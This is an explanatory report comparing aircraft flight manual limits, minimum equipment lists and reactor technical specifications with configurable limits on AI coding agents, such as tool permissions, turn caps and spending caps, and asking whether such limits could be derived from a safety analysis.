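# Operating limits that tie use to a certified design, in aircraft, reactors and AI deployment

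## Design approval, operating limits and the settings of an AI deployment

An operating limit is a binding condition on the use of a machine whose design a regulator has approved. An airliner's flight manual sets maximum speeds and weights, and its minimum equipment list specifies which broken items the airline may leave unrepaired at departure. A nuclear reactor's technical specifications set limits such as the highest permitted pressure and the number of pumps that must work. All three documents keep everyday use within the conditions that engineers examined when they showed the design to be safe.

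AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves have settings that resemble operating limits, such as which tools the system can use, how long it may work before a person checks on it, and how much computation it may use. It is an open question whether a regulator could derive caps on those settings from a safety analysis and hold users to them, as aviation and nuclear regulators do with operating limits.

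### Why an approval is conditional

Manufacturers cannot test a design under every condition. Test pilots fly a new aircraft at particular weights and in particular weather, and reactor engineers calculate what a plant does after particular failures. Strictly speaking, a regulator's finding of safety covers only that range of conditions, called the design envelope. Conditions outside the envelope may be harmless, but nobody has shown that they are.

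The eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the part of the US federal code that governs aircraft approvals, requires a flight manual to give the highest air temperature at which the manufacturer demonstrated engine cooling, unless the manual already carries a temperature limit. The engines might also cool well at higher temperatures, since the figure reflects only what the manufacturer demonstrated.

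Both the machine and its surroundings have to stay the same. According to the same eCFR rules, an applicant may not alter an aircraft between showing that it complies and handing it over for the regulator's tests. If a later change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the whole investigation has to be repeated, the manufacturer needs a new certificate.

Reactor regulation follows the same logic, even when the aim is faster approval. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has issued a final rule that lets applicants reuse the Department of Energy's or the military's earlier safety findings about a reactor design. They must still address any change since that review in the design, its hazards, its site or the safety assumptions.

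### An aircraft: the type certificate and the airline's own authority

The type certificate is the design approval for an aircraft. To obtain one from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a manufacturer submits test reports, computations and the type design, which consists of the drawings, specifications, materials and processes that define the product. The FAA must then find that the design meets the airworthiness rules, or that other factors make up for any shortfall with an equivalent level of safety, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. CustomsMobile's *Type certificate* reproduces the regulation, which includes the operating limitations in the certificate, so the FAA approves a design and its limits together.

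Before it can fly, each aircraft needs not only a type certificate for its design but also a separate document certifying that it conforms to that design and is in a condition for safe operation. The eCFR's *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* also forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft without complying with the limitations in its approved manual.

Long flights over water show most clearly that approving a design is separate from permitting its use. A twin-engine airliner in mid-ocean may be hours from a runway, and if one engine stops, the other has to carry it there. Regulators call such flights ETOPS, for extended operations, and grade them by diversion time, the time needed to reach an alternate airport on the remaining engine. The FAA approves a combination of airframe and engine for up to 180 minutes, for example. Each airline has its own diversion-time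 authority, which the manufacturer must list in its regular reliability reports. An airline with authority for 120 minutes must stay within that limit even if its aircraft could qualify for 180.

Approval for longer diversions requires a lower engine failure rate. The eCFR rules require manufacturers to issue whatever service information is needed to keep in-flight engine shutdowns, averaged across the world fleet over twelve months, at or below a set rate. For 120-minute approval, that rate is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, falling to 0.02 once all operators have made certain required corrections. It is 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond 180 minutes. Multiplying the rate by the diversion time gives a crude estimate of the chance that the second engine also stops during the diversion. The result is about 10 in 100,000 for two hours at 0.05, 6 in 100,000 for three hours at 0.02,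 and 4 in 100,000 for four hours at 0.01. This estimate ignores shared causes, such as contaminated fuel, and the extra load on the surviving engine.

### A reactor: the safety analysis report and the licence

A reactor applicant sets out its case in a safety analysis report. For certification of a standard design, the NRC rules in the eCFR require the report to describe the facility, present its design bases and the limits on its operation, and analyse the design against the site conditions the designer has postulated. In the NRC's newest licensing framework, the eCFR's *Contents of applications for operating licenses; technical information* also requires a report covering both the facility and the limits on its operation.

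Much of the analysis concerns design-basis accidents. NRC's *Design-basis accident* defines one as a postulated accident that a plant must withstand without losing the systems, structures and components that protect public health and safety. The classic case is the rupture of a large coolant pipe. To calculate what follows, engineers have to assume a starting state, including the pressure, the amount of water in the tanks and which pumps were ready to run. The calculation may not apply if the plant is in a different state when the pipe breaks, so operating limits keep the plant in the assumed state.

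Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia illustrates that design approval is separate from permission to operate. The unit is an AP1000, a design that Westinghouse submitted for certification in March 2002. The certification rule appeared in the Federal Register (2006) in January 2006, but it did not entitle anyone to run an AP1000. A company that wants to build one must apply for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation. The text of the AP1000 rule at FindLaw requires the applicant to incorporate the certified design by reference and to meet the rule's other requirements.

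The licence for Vogtle 3 contained 398 sets of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria. The operator finished satisfying them on 29 July 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 3 approved to load fuel*. On 3 August the NRC found that the plant met the criteria, and its *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3; Operation Under a Combined License* (2022) allowed operation "in accordance with the terms and conditions of the license". Unlike the certification, the 2022 finding was about whether this particular plant matched what the NRC had approved. It came more than sixteen years after the certification rule, but much of that time went into revising the design and building the plant, so the gap doesn't show that regulators had doubts.

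Design approvals also become outdated. *US NRC Approves Exemption Request For Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification* (Dalton, 2026) reports that Westinghouse is seeking to renew the AP1000 certification and update it based on experience at Vogtle. The licensing rules may soon change too. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page overhaul that the NRC proposed in the summer of 2026.

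### Model, agent and scaffold

The AI counterpart of an aircraft in service is a model in a particular deployment configuration. A language model is a trained program that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. By itself it can only reply. It becomes an agent when surrounding software gives it tools, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results so it can continue. Researchers call that software a scaffold. The AI developer Anthropic calls it a harness, and writes in the glossary for its coding agent, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

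Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* illustrates this loop with a small job. A developer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file that handles logins. The model first requests a run of the test suite, and the scaffold runs it and returns three failures. Next the model reads the file and its tests. Then it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The loop ends when the model writes a short report without requesting another tool. With a cap of two rounds of tool use, the agent would have stopped after reading the files, before changing anything.

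Tool access is the first of the three settings. A developer can let the agent use some tools freely, block others, and require approval for the rest, down to individual commands. Even a short list of tools can give the agent a great deal of power. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that an agent with terminal access can run any command its user could. The guide also describes several permission modes. In one, the agent asks before each file edit or shell command. In another, a second model screens most actions and blocks the risky ones.

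The cap on turns is the closest control for autonomy duration, the time an agent may act without human approval. It counts round trips, not minutes, so a turn might be a quick file read or a test suite that runs for hours.

Developers can control the inference budget with a spending cap and an effort level. The cap stops the agent at a chosen dollar amount, which includes spending by any subagents (helper agents it starts). The effort level governs how much the model reasons at each step, and therefore how many tokens it uses. Twenty turns at the highest effort can use far more computation than twenty at the lowest. Turns and spending are both unlimited unless the developer sets a limit.

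### What an approval of an AI system would have to cover

AI deployment has all these ways to limit use but no approved design to give the limits meaning. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, made this point using aviation. Type certification approves a particular vehicle design against specific requirements, never a "generic" vehicle. She argued that most AI assessments come close to certifying a generic vehicle, because they audit a system's general properties without regard to where or how people will use it. She proposed starting from the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions that a system's designers intended it to handle.

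Later measurements support her. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and concludes that testing a model through its direct interface mischaracterises its safety as an agent. Yet developers seldom publish tests of the whole system. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only four have system cards, the developers' published safety documents, that deal specifically with the agent. For 25 of the 30, the developers disclose no internal safety results. They may have unpublished results, but a regulator relying on the public record would mostly lack the evidence needed to set operating limits.

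A more basic objection is that testing before release cannot be sufficient for AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that certain problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that approval of an agent therefore requires continuing reassessment. This objection applies more to one-time approval than to certification as practised in aviation, where aircraft manufacturers report engine reliability to the FAA every month and must report certain failures within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred.

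The pace of change is harder to accommodate. According to Anthropic's guide, from one release of Claude Code onward, interactive terminal sessions start by default in the mode where a second model does the screening. Previously, this was the default only for customers on certain plans, so for everyone else a routine software update changed how much the agent could do without asking.

### Four questions to ask of any limit

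By law, a reactor's operating limits must be derived from a safety analysis. For example, according to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, if the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the technical specifications set the same limit. A developer can cap a coding agent at twenty turns without any calculation to support that number. To derive a cap on running time as ETOPS does, someone would have to know how often the agent fails per hour and how severe the failures are.

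Some limited quantities are easier to measure during use than others. A gauge can measure pressure, but an agent's turns are harder to count because definitions of a turn differ. Anthropic's developer guide defines a turn as one round trip of tool use, while its glossary for the same product defines it as everything from a user's message to the end of the reply, however many tools the agent uses. In some set-ups, if a message is still waiting when the agent reaches its cap, the count restarts from zero. Dollars are easier to meter, but a price cut would let the same cap buy more computation.

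When a reactor breaches an operating limit, its operator must take prescribed actions and, in serious cases, shut it down. Claude Code responds to a breach by stopping the loop and returning an error, which may leave a job half done. A user can reverse the agent's file edits, but the tool's restore function does not undo changes to outside databases or services.

Finally, the limits differ in who may change them. Once the NRC has approved a plant's technical specifications, they are attached to the operating licence, and control room staff cannot change them. In Claude Code, the developer chooses the caps. An organisation can impose some settings that its staff cannot override. This separates those who set the limits from those who work under them, but the organisation can undo it at any time.

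### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Rules and the engineering documents behind them are the best evidence of how regulators derive a limit and whom it binds, but they are poor evidence of whether people obey it. Studying compliance requires accident investigations and violation records, which reconstruct in detail how crews and operators exceeded a limit or how a limit turned out to be wrong. However, investigators examine failures and don't record the flights that a limit kept safe, and the number of recorded violations depends partly on how hard inspectors looked.

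For AI, proposals show which schemes their proponents think workable and where critics expect trouble, but not whether any of the schemes would work. In experiments, researchers can vary one setting while holding the model fixed, which is the only way to isolate the effect of an extra tool or a larger budget, but the tasks may only loosely resemble real work. Driverless cars and commercial agents provide evidence from real use, though the public record is limited to what companies choose or are required to disclose. Tests of enforcement technology can show that a cap holds against a user who wants to evade it, but not whether the cap is set at the right number.

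## Aircraft flight manual limitations

Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the US rules on flight manual limits for airliners and larger business jets. The rules cover how manufacturers determine the limits and communicate them to the crew.

### What a manufacturer must limit

The eCFR text of Part 25 requires limits on speed, weight, balance, load factor, engine settings, air temperature, altitude, crew size and kinds of operation. Balance concerns the centre of gravity, which moves with the passengers, cargo and fuel. If it is too far back, the aircraft becomes unstable, and if it is too far forward, the pilot may be unable to raise the nose. Load factor, the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight, is 1 in level flight and rises in a turn or a pull-up. The permitted kinds of operation, such as flight at night, in icing conditions or by instruments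 alone, depend partly on the equipment installed.

Many of these limits are the most extreme conditions under which the manufacturer showed that the aircraft complies with the rest of Part 25. They include the maximum takeoff weights and the limits on altitude, temperature, wind and runway slope.

A limit can also keep an aircraft out of conditions in which its manufacturer chose not to prove that it can operate safely. Unusually large drops of supercooled water can freeze on parts of a wing that ordinary de-icing equipment doesn't protect. For aircraft under 60,000 pounds, and for heavier ones whose controls have a direct mechanical link to the pilot's, Part 25 offers three routes to approval for icing flight. The manufacturer can show that the aircraft operates safely in all of these large-drop conditions, in a chosen portion of them, or only that it can detect them and get out safely.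 Under either of the last two options, an operating limit prohibits crews from deliberately flying into the conditions in which safe operation wasn't shown, and requires them to leave if they encounter those conditions.

However, the highest value tested is not always a limit. The FAA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012), which is non-binding guidance, lets a manufacturer print, outside the limitations section, the strongest crosswind its test pilots handled, provided that wind did not prove limiting. Pilots may then legally land in a stronger crosswind. Tailwind is treated more strictly, and is normally capped at 10 knots unless the manufacturer demonstrates a higher value.

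### A weight limit worked out

If an engine fails on takeoff, the aircraft must still be able to climb on its remaining thrust. For a twin-engine aircraft with its landing gear up, the eCFR's *§ 25.121 Climb* sets a minimum gradient of 2.4 per cent, or 24 metres for every kilometre flown. The minimum is 2.7 per cent for three engines and 3.0 per cent for four. It is probably lower for twins because they lose half their thrust when one engine fails, while a four-engine aircraft loses only a quarter.

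In a shallow, steady climb, the gradient is approximately:

gradient ≈ thrust ÷ weight − drag ÷ lift

A hypothetical twin-engine aircraft with one engine failed has 100 kilonewtons (kN) of thrust and produces 12 times as much lift as drag. Its drag is therefore about 8.3 per cent of its weight. Climbing at a gradient of 2.4 per cent requires extra thrust equal to 2.4 per cent of weight, so total thrust must be at least 10.7 per cent of weight. This limits the aircraft's weight to 932 kN, a mass of about 95 tonnes.

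Engines give less thrust in hot air. If the same engine produces only 90 kN on a hot day, the weight limit drops to about 85.5 tonnes, a reduction equal to roughly a hundred passengers with their luggage. The manual therefore contains charts of permitted weight by temperature and airport elevation, as well as a fixed maximum. A cap on an AI agent's running time might similarly have to vary with the tools the agent has.

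Suppose a crew ignores the chart and takes off on the hot day at 95 tonnes. With both engines running, the aircraft climbs at a gradient of about 11 per cent, and nothing seems wrong. If one engine stops, the gradient falls to 1.3 per cent, little more than half of what the rule requires. A crew could fly overweight for years without learning how dangerous it was, because the limit guards against engine failure, which happens on very few flights.

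Real manuals cover more cases than this one. According to the FAA guidance, the climb-limited weight is the lowest of the weights allowed at three stages of the takeoff: with the gear down, when a twin needs only a positive gradient; with the gear up; and at the end of the takeoff path, when a twin needs 1.2 per cent. Tyre speed or brake energy limits may reduce the permitted weight further.

Takeoff calculations include an additional reserve for clearing hills and buildings near the runway. The eCFR's *§ 25.115 Takeoff flight path* deducts 0.8 percentage points from a twin-engine aircraft's climb gradient, so an aircraft that climbs 72 metres over three kilometres is credited with only 48. The eCFR's *§ 121.189 Airplanes* applies these figures to airlines. A jet may not take off above the weight its manual lists for the airport's elevation and current temperature. For modern types, the reduced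 flight path must also clear every obstacle by 35 feet vertically, or by set distances to the side. Where conditions differ from those used in the charts, eCFR rules allow the airline to interpolate if the result is substantially as accurate as a direct test.

### The margin above the speed limit

Part 25 defines the maximum operating speed as a speed that a crew may not deliberately exceed in climb, cruise or descent, except with authorisation for flight tests or pilot training. This limit depends on two speeds that engineers choose early in the design. It may not be higher than the design cruising speed, and it must be far enough below the design dive speed that accidentally reaching the dive speed is highly improbable.

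The eCFR's *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds* gives manufacturers two ways to set the gap between cruising and dive speed. The simpler way is to keep the cruising speed at or below 80 per cent of the dive speed, so a cruising speed of 340 knots needs a dive speed of at least 425. The other is to calculate what happens in an upset in which the aircraft descends for 20 seconds along a path 7.5 degrees below its original one, then pulls up at 1.5 times the force of gravity. Gravity adds roughly 50 knots in such a dive if one ignores the growing drag, which could justify a dive speed nearer 390 knots. The gap must also be large enough to allow for gusts, instrument errors and differences between individual airframes. At high altitude, where the limit is a Mach number (a fraction of the speed of sound), the default gap is 0.07. A manufacturer can argue for a smaller gap, but the minimum is 0.05.

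Flight tests can then lower the operating limit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.253 High-speed characteristics* (2024) requires manufacturers to simulate the events likely to make an aircraft speed up by accident. An older circular, the FAA's *AC 25.253-1A*, starts from the dive speed and subtracts the overshoot that test pilots measure, then 3 knots for differences between aircraft of the same design and 6 for equipment tolerances. If the invented aircraft overshot by 45 knots, its limit could be at most 390 − 45 − 3 − 6 = 336 knots, although the design cruising speed would have allowed 340.

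A limit derived this way protects only against the events that the engineers considered, and crews can read too much into it, as the manoeuvring speed shows. The lift that a wing can produce before it stalls grows with the square of speed. An aircraft that stalls at 150 knots can generate lift of at most 2.5 times its weight at 237 knots, which is 150 times the square root of 2.5. If its structure can bear a load factor of 2.5, a hard pull on the controls at that speed will stall the wing before the structure breaks. This reasoning covers a single pull in one direction, but not a pilot who pushes the rudder rapidly from side to side and overloads the tail fin. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airplane Flight Manual* now requires manuals to warn, where the design makes it relevant, that rapid and large alternating control inputs may cause structural failure even below the manoeuvring speed.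 The FAA added that wording in 2010, nearly nine years after the crash of American Airlines Flight 587.

### From the certificate to the cockpit

Part 25 requires the manufacturer to supply a manual with each aircraft and to keep the approved parts separate from the rest. Under the FAA's guidance, every approved page should carry the words "FAA Approved" and a date or revision number, and limits should be written in mandatory language. Unapproved data, such as landing distances on slush, should appear in a different section, labeled as guidance.

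Airlines must follow the manual's limits, but they have more freedom with its operating procedures, even though the FAA approves those too. The guidance includes a suggested notice telling airlines that they may develop equivalent procedures of their own. Airline crews seldom consult the approved manual in flight, because they work from a separate operating manual with checklists and system descriptions. For many airliners, the approved manual has become mainly a reference document.

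Markings and placards show the crew some of the limits. On engine instruments, a red line marks each maximum or minimum safe limit, a green arc the normal range and a yellow arc the takeoff and precautionary range. A placard in clear view of each pilot gives the maximum speeds for extending the flaps, and placards in the cargo compartments give the maximum weight allowed there. All markings and placards must be conspicuous and hard to erase.

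The eCFR's *§ 91.9 Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* makes the placards as binding as the manual, so overloading a cargo compartment breaks the same rule as exceeding the maximum speed. The rule's one exception allows a helicopter using a heliport built over water to pass briefly through a prohibited combination of height and speed, if it could ditch there safely and is amphibious or has flotation gear.

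### Limits that the aircraft enforces

Most limits work only if people respect them. Nothing in a typical airliner physically prevents an overweight takeoff. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Equipment and Operating Requirements for Large and Transport Category Aircraft* (2010) requires an audible overspeed warning, but the warning does not slow the aircraft. Part 25 requires manufacturers to set a recommended speed for rough air so that turbulence doesn't trigger the warning too often. At lower altitudes, this speed is normally at least 35 knots below the maximum.

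Some devices make a restricted setting harder to select without blocking it. When a manufacturer gives up a landing flap setting to meet noise rules, the FAA guidance calls for a placard and a physical obstacle, for example a crushable guard over that part of the flap lever's travel. Emergency procedures may still use the setting, and a pilot who needs it can push the lever through the guard.

Other limits are built into the aircraft. Part 25 lets a manufacturer leave out certain engine limits if the design makes it impossible to exceed them in normal operation. Some aircraft with computerised flight controls have high-speed protection, software that starts to slow the aircraft as soon as it goes too fast. In some designs the pilot cannot override it.

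If software limits an aircraft's speed, the manufacturer may ask for a smaller structural margin. According to a Federal Register notice, Gulfstream has proposed a narrower gap between cruising and dive speed for its GVII-G400 business jet because the jet has high-speed protection. For earlier aircraft of this kind, regulators required an additional calculation for a dive at 15 degrees instead of 7.5.

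European and American rules differ on the design dive speed. The FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Topic 31 VDF/MDF vs. VD/MD* (2020) explains that Europe had written criteria for aircraft with high-speed protection into its general certification rules, while the FAA imposed them through special conditions for individual designs. The US text of July 2026 still contains only the 7.5-degree dive criterion. Most of the other European requirements for operating limits, in EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* and the paragraphs that follow it, match the American ones almost word for word.

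The committee's report also records a dispute about testing. Test pilots are supposed to demonstrate that an aircraft handles safely at speeds well above its operating limit, but on a protected aircraft the software may prevent them from reaching those speeds. The manufacturers wanted only a limited check beyond the protected range. They argued that gusts strong enough to push an aircraft that far are very rare, that the excursion would last a few seconds, and that flying such tests with modified software has its own risks. They added that strict test requirements could discourage the use of protection altogether, and pointed to a recent US programme that had omitted protection at high Mach numbers.

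The FAA's representative replied that severe gusts may eventually occur in service, and that it is better to take the risk in a controlled test than to discover a problem with passengers on board. The manufacturers had cited a service record that showed no sign of structural weakness, even after large overspeeds. That record is reassuring about structures, but it is weaker evidence about handling in gusts that hardly any aircraft has met. The working group eventually agreed that test pilots should reach the higher speeds, with the protection disabled or modified where necessary, and that qualitative judgements could replace some of the numerical pass marks. The committee accepted the report unanimously in June 2020.

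### Changing an approved limit

To raise a limit, a manufacturer has to apply to amend its type certificate, show compliance at the new value and issue revised pages that mark the changes, for example with a bar in the margin. A different company that modifies the aircraft, for example by turning it into a freighter, needs a supplemental type certificate. Its new limits usually go into a supplement at the back of the manual, and this supplement can override the original text. An airline may also write a supplement but has to submit it to the FAA for approval. The FAA delegates approval of some minor revisions to designated engineers.

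The manual's list of compatible supplements covers only those the aircraft manufacturer produced, so anyone who installs two modifications from other companies has to establish that they work together.

The approved conditions can also cover software versions. The FAA guidance offers model wording for the limitations section requiring the software version named in a system's pilot's guide to match the version displayed on the equipment. An airline whose manual included this wording would be outside its limits if it updated the software but not the guide. No regulator had to approve a matching document when an update to Claude Code changed how much the agent could do without asking.

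Some limits have little to do with safety. An airline can choose a lower maximum weight than the structure allows, and the FAA guidance lists "customer option" among the possible reasons for a weight limit. Environmental rules create others. Under *14 CFR 38.23*, if a manufacturer establishes an aircraft's fuel efficiency at less than its maximum certificated takeoff weight, the lower weight becomes an operating limit. The manual therefore has to state which of several weights is the most restrictive, since crews must comply with a limit whatever the reason for it.

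### Emergencies and penalties

Pilots may break a flight manual limit in an emergency that requires immediate action. The eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* allows them to deviate in such an emergency from any rule in Part 91, which includes the duty to obey the manual. For instance, if a fire breaks out soon after takeoff, the captain of an airliner can land at once, even if fuel for a long flight puts the aircraft far above its maximum landing weight. The pilot needs no prior permission but must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) describes this authority as covering only two subparts of Part 91, one of which contains the flight manual rule.

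The pilot's authority to exceed a limit extends only as far as the emergency requires. It may be of no use if the aircraft prevents the pilot from exceeding the limit, for example through speed protection that the crew cannot override.

The flight manual rule contains no penalty. Under the aviation statute in Title 49 of the US Code, the FAA can suspend or revoke the certificate of a pilot or an airline, or seek a civil penalty. It can also close a less serious case with a warning or retraining. Whether a pilot has violated a limit can depend on intent. Crews must not deliberately exceed the maximum speed, so a gust that carries an aircraft past it does not by itself put the pilot in breach.

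## Minimum equipment lists

Engineers certify an aircraft on the assumption that its equipment works at departure. Parts break in service, often at airports that have no spare. According to FAA figures cited in *Minimum Equipment Lists* (Hessburg, 2000), delays cost airlines $2.5 billion and passengers $7 billion in 1994. Those totals seem to cover delays from all causes, but they show why airlines don't want to ground an aircraft for every fault.

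Regulators use two lists to let airlines fly with some faults. The master minimum equipment list (MMEL) for an aircraft type states which items may be out of order at departure and under what conditions. Each airline then writes its own minimum equipment list (MEL), which may be stricter than the MMEL but not looser.

### Equipment that is not on the list

The eCFR's *Inoperative instruments and equipment* forbids takeoff with broken equipment unless the aircraft has an approved minimum equipment list and the flight meets all of the list's conditions. Any item that affects airworthiness must work if the list omits it, even if the flight has no apparent need for it, so the list doesn't have to mention parts such as wings or engines.

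An MEL may not include equipment that the certification standards require and that is essential in all operating conditions, or equipment that the operating rules require for a specific kind of flight. It also may not include equipment that an airworthiness directive (a mandatory FAA order about a particular type of aircraft or equipment) requires to work, unless the directive allows otherwise. Galley ovens and seat-back screens come under a separate programme for nonessential equipment.

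Owners of small piston-engined aircraft may fly with a broken item and no MEL if no rule requires the item, someone has removed it or disabled and labelled it, and a pilot or mechanic decides that it is not a hazard. Airlines need an MEL to fly with a broken item, so specialists have judged the fault in advance, away from the pressure to depart on time.

The MEL applies until the pilot sets takeoff power. If something breaks while the aircraft is taxiing, the airline must repair the fault or formally defer it before takeoff, and some deferrals require a return to the gate. For a fault after takeoff, the crew follow the flight manual and their checklists instead, and the airline must deal with the fault before the next departure.

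### How the FAA and the airline write the lists

The manufacturer drafts a list while the aircraft is being certified. A Flight Operations Evaluation Board of FAA specialists in operations, avionics, airworthiness and certification then reviews the draft and develops the MMEL from it, according to the FAA's *Minimum Equipment Requirements for General Aviation Operations Under FAR Part 91* (1991).

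Since January 2026, manufacturers have been able to run the board's administration and publish the finished list on their own websites, according to the FAA's *Original Equipment Manufacturer (OEM) Managed Flight Operations Evaluation Board (FOEB)* (2026). The FAA still signs the approval, and it can revise a list itself if the manufacturer ignores a request to do so.

An airline bases its minimum equipment list on the master minimum equipment list (MMEL), leaving out equipment that its aircraft don't carry. It also has to replace vague wording, because one MMEL serves many kinds of operator. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) gives the example of distance measuring equipment, a radio navigation aid. The MMEL allows this equipment to be broken "as required by 14 CFR", which refers to the whole of the federal aviation rules. The airline's list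 might instead allow the fault on flights that stay below 24,000 feet, which a pilot can check.

Local FAA inspectors review the airline's draft along with its equipment list, training material and repair programme, normally within 90 days. If they approve the draft, the FAA authorises its use through the airline's operations specifications, which set out what the airline may do and on what terms. Under the repair programme, the airline must record when it deferred each fault and plan for parts and staff. Supervisors must review the reason for any delay and the number of deferred faults on each aircraft.

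The authorisation is conditional. The FAA's *Minimum Equipment List (MEL) Requirements* (1991), which still shapes the system, requires airlines to meet all the conditions in both the MEL and the operations specifications. Private operators of larger aircraft hold a letter of authorisation instead. Under the template in the FAA's *Revised Minimum Equipment List (MEL) LOA D095 and LOA D195 Templates* (2025), the letter becomes invalid if the operator does not comply with it.

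The 1991 rule also gives pilots direct access to the MEL before every flight. Airline and manufacturer associations objected to the original proposal, which would have required access during flight as well. They argued that the MEL is for preparing a flight and is unsuitable for use in the air. The FAA agreed and dropped the in-flight requirement, but it refused to let pilots rely on a radio or telephone call to maintenance staff, because a conversation might leave out something essential.

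MMELs change often. The FAA's *Master Minimum Equipment List* (2026) for the Boeing 737 had reached revision 63a by May 2026. The letter marks a revision that is optional for airlines. For a whole-number revision, they should submit matching changes within 90 days. If a revision shortens the time allowed for a repair, faults already deferred keep their old deadline.

Equipment that airlines add after certification is harder to cover because the original evaluation board never reviewed it. An FAA notice describes a period when airlines could continue to defer repairs to modifications that the agency had not evaluated for this purpose, as long as they answered inspectors' requests and the practice posed no hazard. Current guidance lets the local FAA office evaluate some of these items if the MMEL already lists the basic type of equipment, such as an autopilot.

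### Reading an entry

The 2023 guidance reproduces one complete entry, which airlines with an approved programme for nonessential equipment copy word for word into their MELs. The first column gives the system's number and name in the industry-wide numbering scheme, 25, "Equipment / Furnishings".

The repair interval column contains a dash because the airline's programme sets the deadline, and the number installed column contains one because cabins differ. The number required for dispatch is zero, so the aircraft may leave with none of these items working. An entry for a safety system would normally have a letter and two figures in these columns. For a hypothetical set of fuel pumps, "C, 3, 2" would mean that the airline has ten days to repair a failed pump, that the aircraft has three pumps, and that it may depart with two working.

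The last column, "Remarks or Exceptions", sets the conditions. In this entry, items may be inoperative, damaged or missing if the airline defers them under its programme, and any maintenance and operating procedures must be available to the crew. A note excludes ashtrays on the outside of lavatory doors from the nonessential items, probably because a passenger who smokes illegally needs a safe place to put out the cigarette.

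MMELs mark those procedures with the letters M and O. An M means someone, usually a mechanic, must do something before the aircraft flies, such as locking a valve closed. An O procedure concerns planning or flying. If a satellite navigation unit is broken, for example, the dispatcher may have to plan a route along conventional airways.

### How a manufacturer or airline justifies a fault

To add an item to a master minimum equipment list (MMEL), an applicant must tell the FAA what the item does, what takes over its function when it fails, and how the failure would affect the crew's workload and the aircraft's capability in an emergency. The applicant must also identify the next most critical failure, which is the one that would matter most with the item already out of service.

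Many entries rely on redundancy, as when two of three pumps can do the work of all three. Others restrict the flight so that it doesn't need the broken item. An aircraft with faulty de-icing equipment can stay out of icing conditions, and one without a landing light can fly by day. Hessburg gives the example of an aircraft with a failed pressurisation system, which can still fly safely at 10,000 feet or below, where the occupants can breathe the outside air, or higher if they have supplemental oxygen.

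Such restrictions can be costly. A jet burns more fuel at low altitude, so the dispatcher has to recalculate the fuel load and perhaps leave some cargo behind. Other entries limit the aircraft's weight or the weather it may fly in, or bar it from ETOPS flights until the airline makes the repair.

A made-up case shows why the next failure matters so much. An aircraft has two generators and can fly safely on either, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour of flight. The chance of being left with no working generator during a five-hour flight is about 1 in 4 million if both work at the start, but 1 in 2,000 if one is already broken, which is 2,000 times as high. If losing both would be catastrophic, the entry would have to require a third source of power or some other protection.

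### Repair intervals

The risk also grows with the number of flights. If the aircraft in the example flies ten hours a day with one generator broken, the chance that the second will fail is 0.3 per cent over three days, 1 per cent over ten days and 11 per cent over 120 days. A repair deadline limits this risk. Reactor operators work to similar deadlines, called completion times.

The FAA's 2023 guidance gives four repair categories:

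| Category | Time allowed for repair | Extension the airline may grant itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | As the entry specifies | None |
| B | 3 days | One, of up to 3 days |
| C | 10 days | One, of up to 10 days |
| D | 120 days | None |

Repair deadlines are normally counted in consecutive calendar days, starting the day after the fault is recorded. If a crew reports a category B fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January, the airline has until the end of 29 January to repair it. A category A deadline can instead be counted in flights or hours, starting when the airline defers the repair. An airline that extends a deadline should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and it needs the agency's approval for any further extension. The FAA can withdraw the privilege of extending deadlines if an airline abuses it.

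Probably no one calculates these intervals separately for each item. The FAA does not ask for a failure rate, although it can request more information. A draft revision of the FAA's *Master Minimum Equipment List* for the Boeing 787 cut one item's interval from 120 days to 10 to match a related entry, whose interval came from a general FAA policy letter. Standard categories are easy to apply and enforce, but they are much less precise than the climb calculation behind a takeoff weight limit.

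### Faults in combination

An aircraft may have several deferred faults at once, each acceptable alone. Evaluators can't examine every combination, because a list of 100 items contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

Entries in a minimum equipment list can include conditions that account for foreseen interactions between failures. The FAA's *Final Comment Log* (2022) for a revision of the 737 list includes an air-conditioning item that may be broken in the closed position only if both packs, which supply conditioned air, and any recirculation fans run while the aircraft taxis. An aircraft with a broken pack could not meet this condition, even if another entry allowed it to fly with one pack. The FAA supplied the full wording of the condition after a reviewer noticed that the draft entry seemed to be missing some text.

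Human judgement is the safeguard against combinations of faults that nobody foresaw. The 2023 guidance tells airline staff to consider how several faults could affect one another and what else might fail during the flight. It gives no method for doing this and sets no general limit on the number of deferred faults. Hessburg points out that a captain can insist on a repair even if the MEL permits the flight. However, the captain may have only a few minutes to work out how the systems interact.

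An emergency checklist may call for equipment that is out of order. Two commenters on the 1991 rule reported that this had happened to pilots, and asked the FAA to keep any equipment used in emergency procedures off MMELs. The FAA replied that its evaluators already consider emergency procedures when they approve an MMEL, and suggested that the problem lay in the commenters' own MELs. That may have been true, but the reply did not address the possibility that two faults, each harmless alone, could together disable a procedure.

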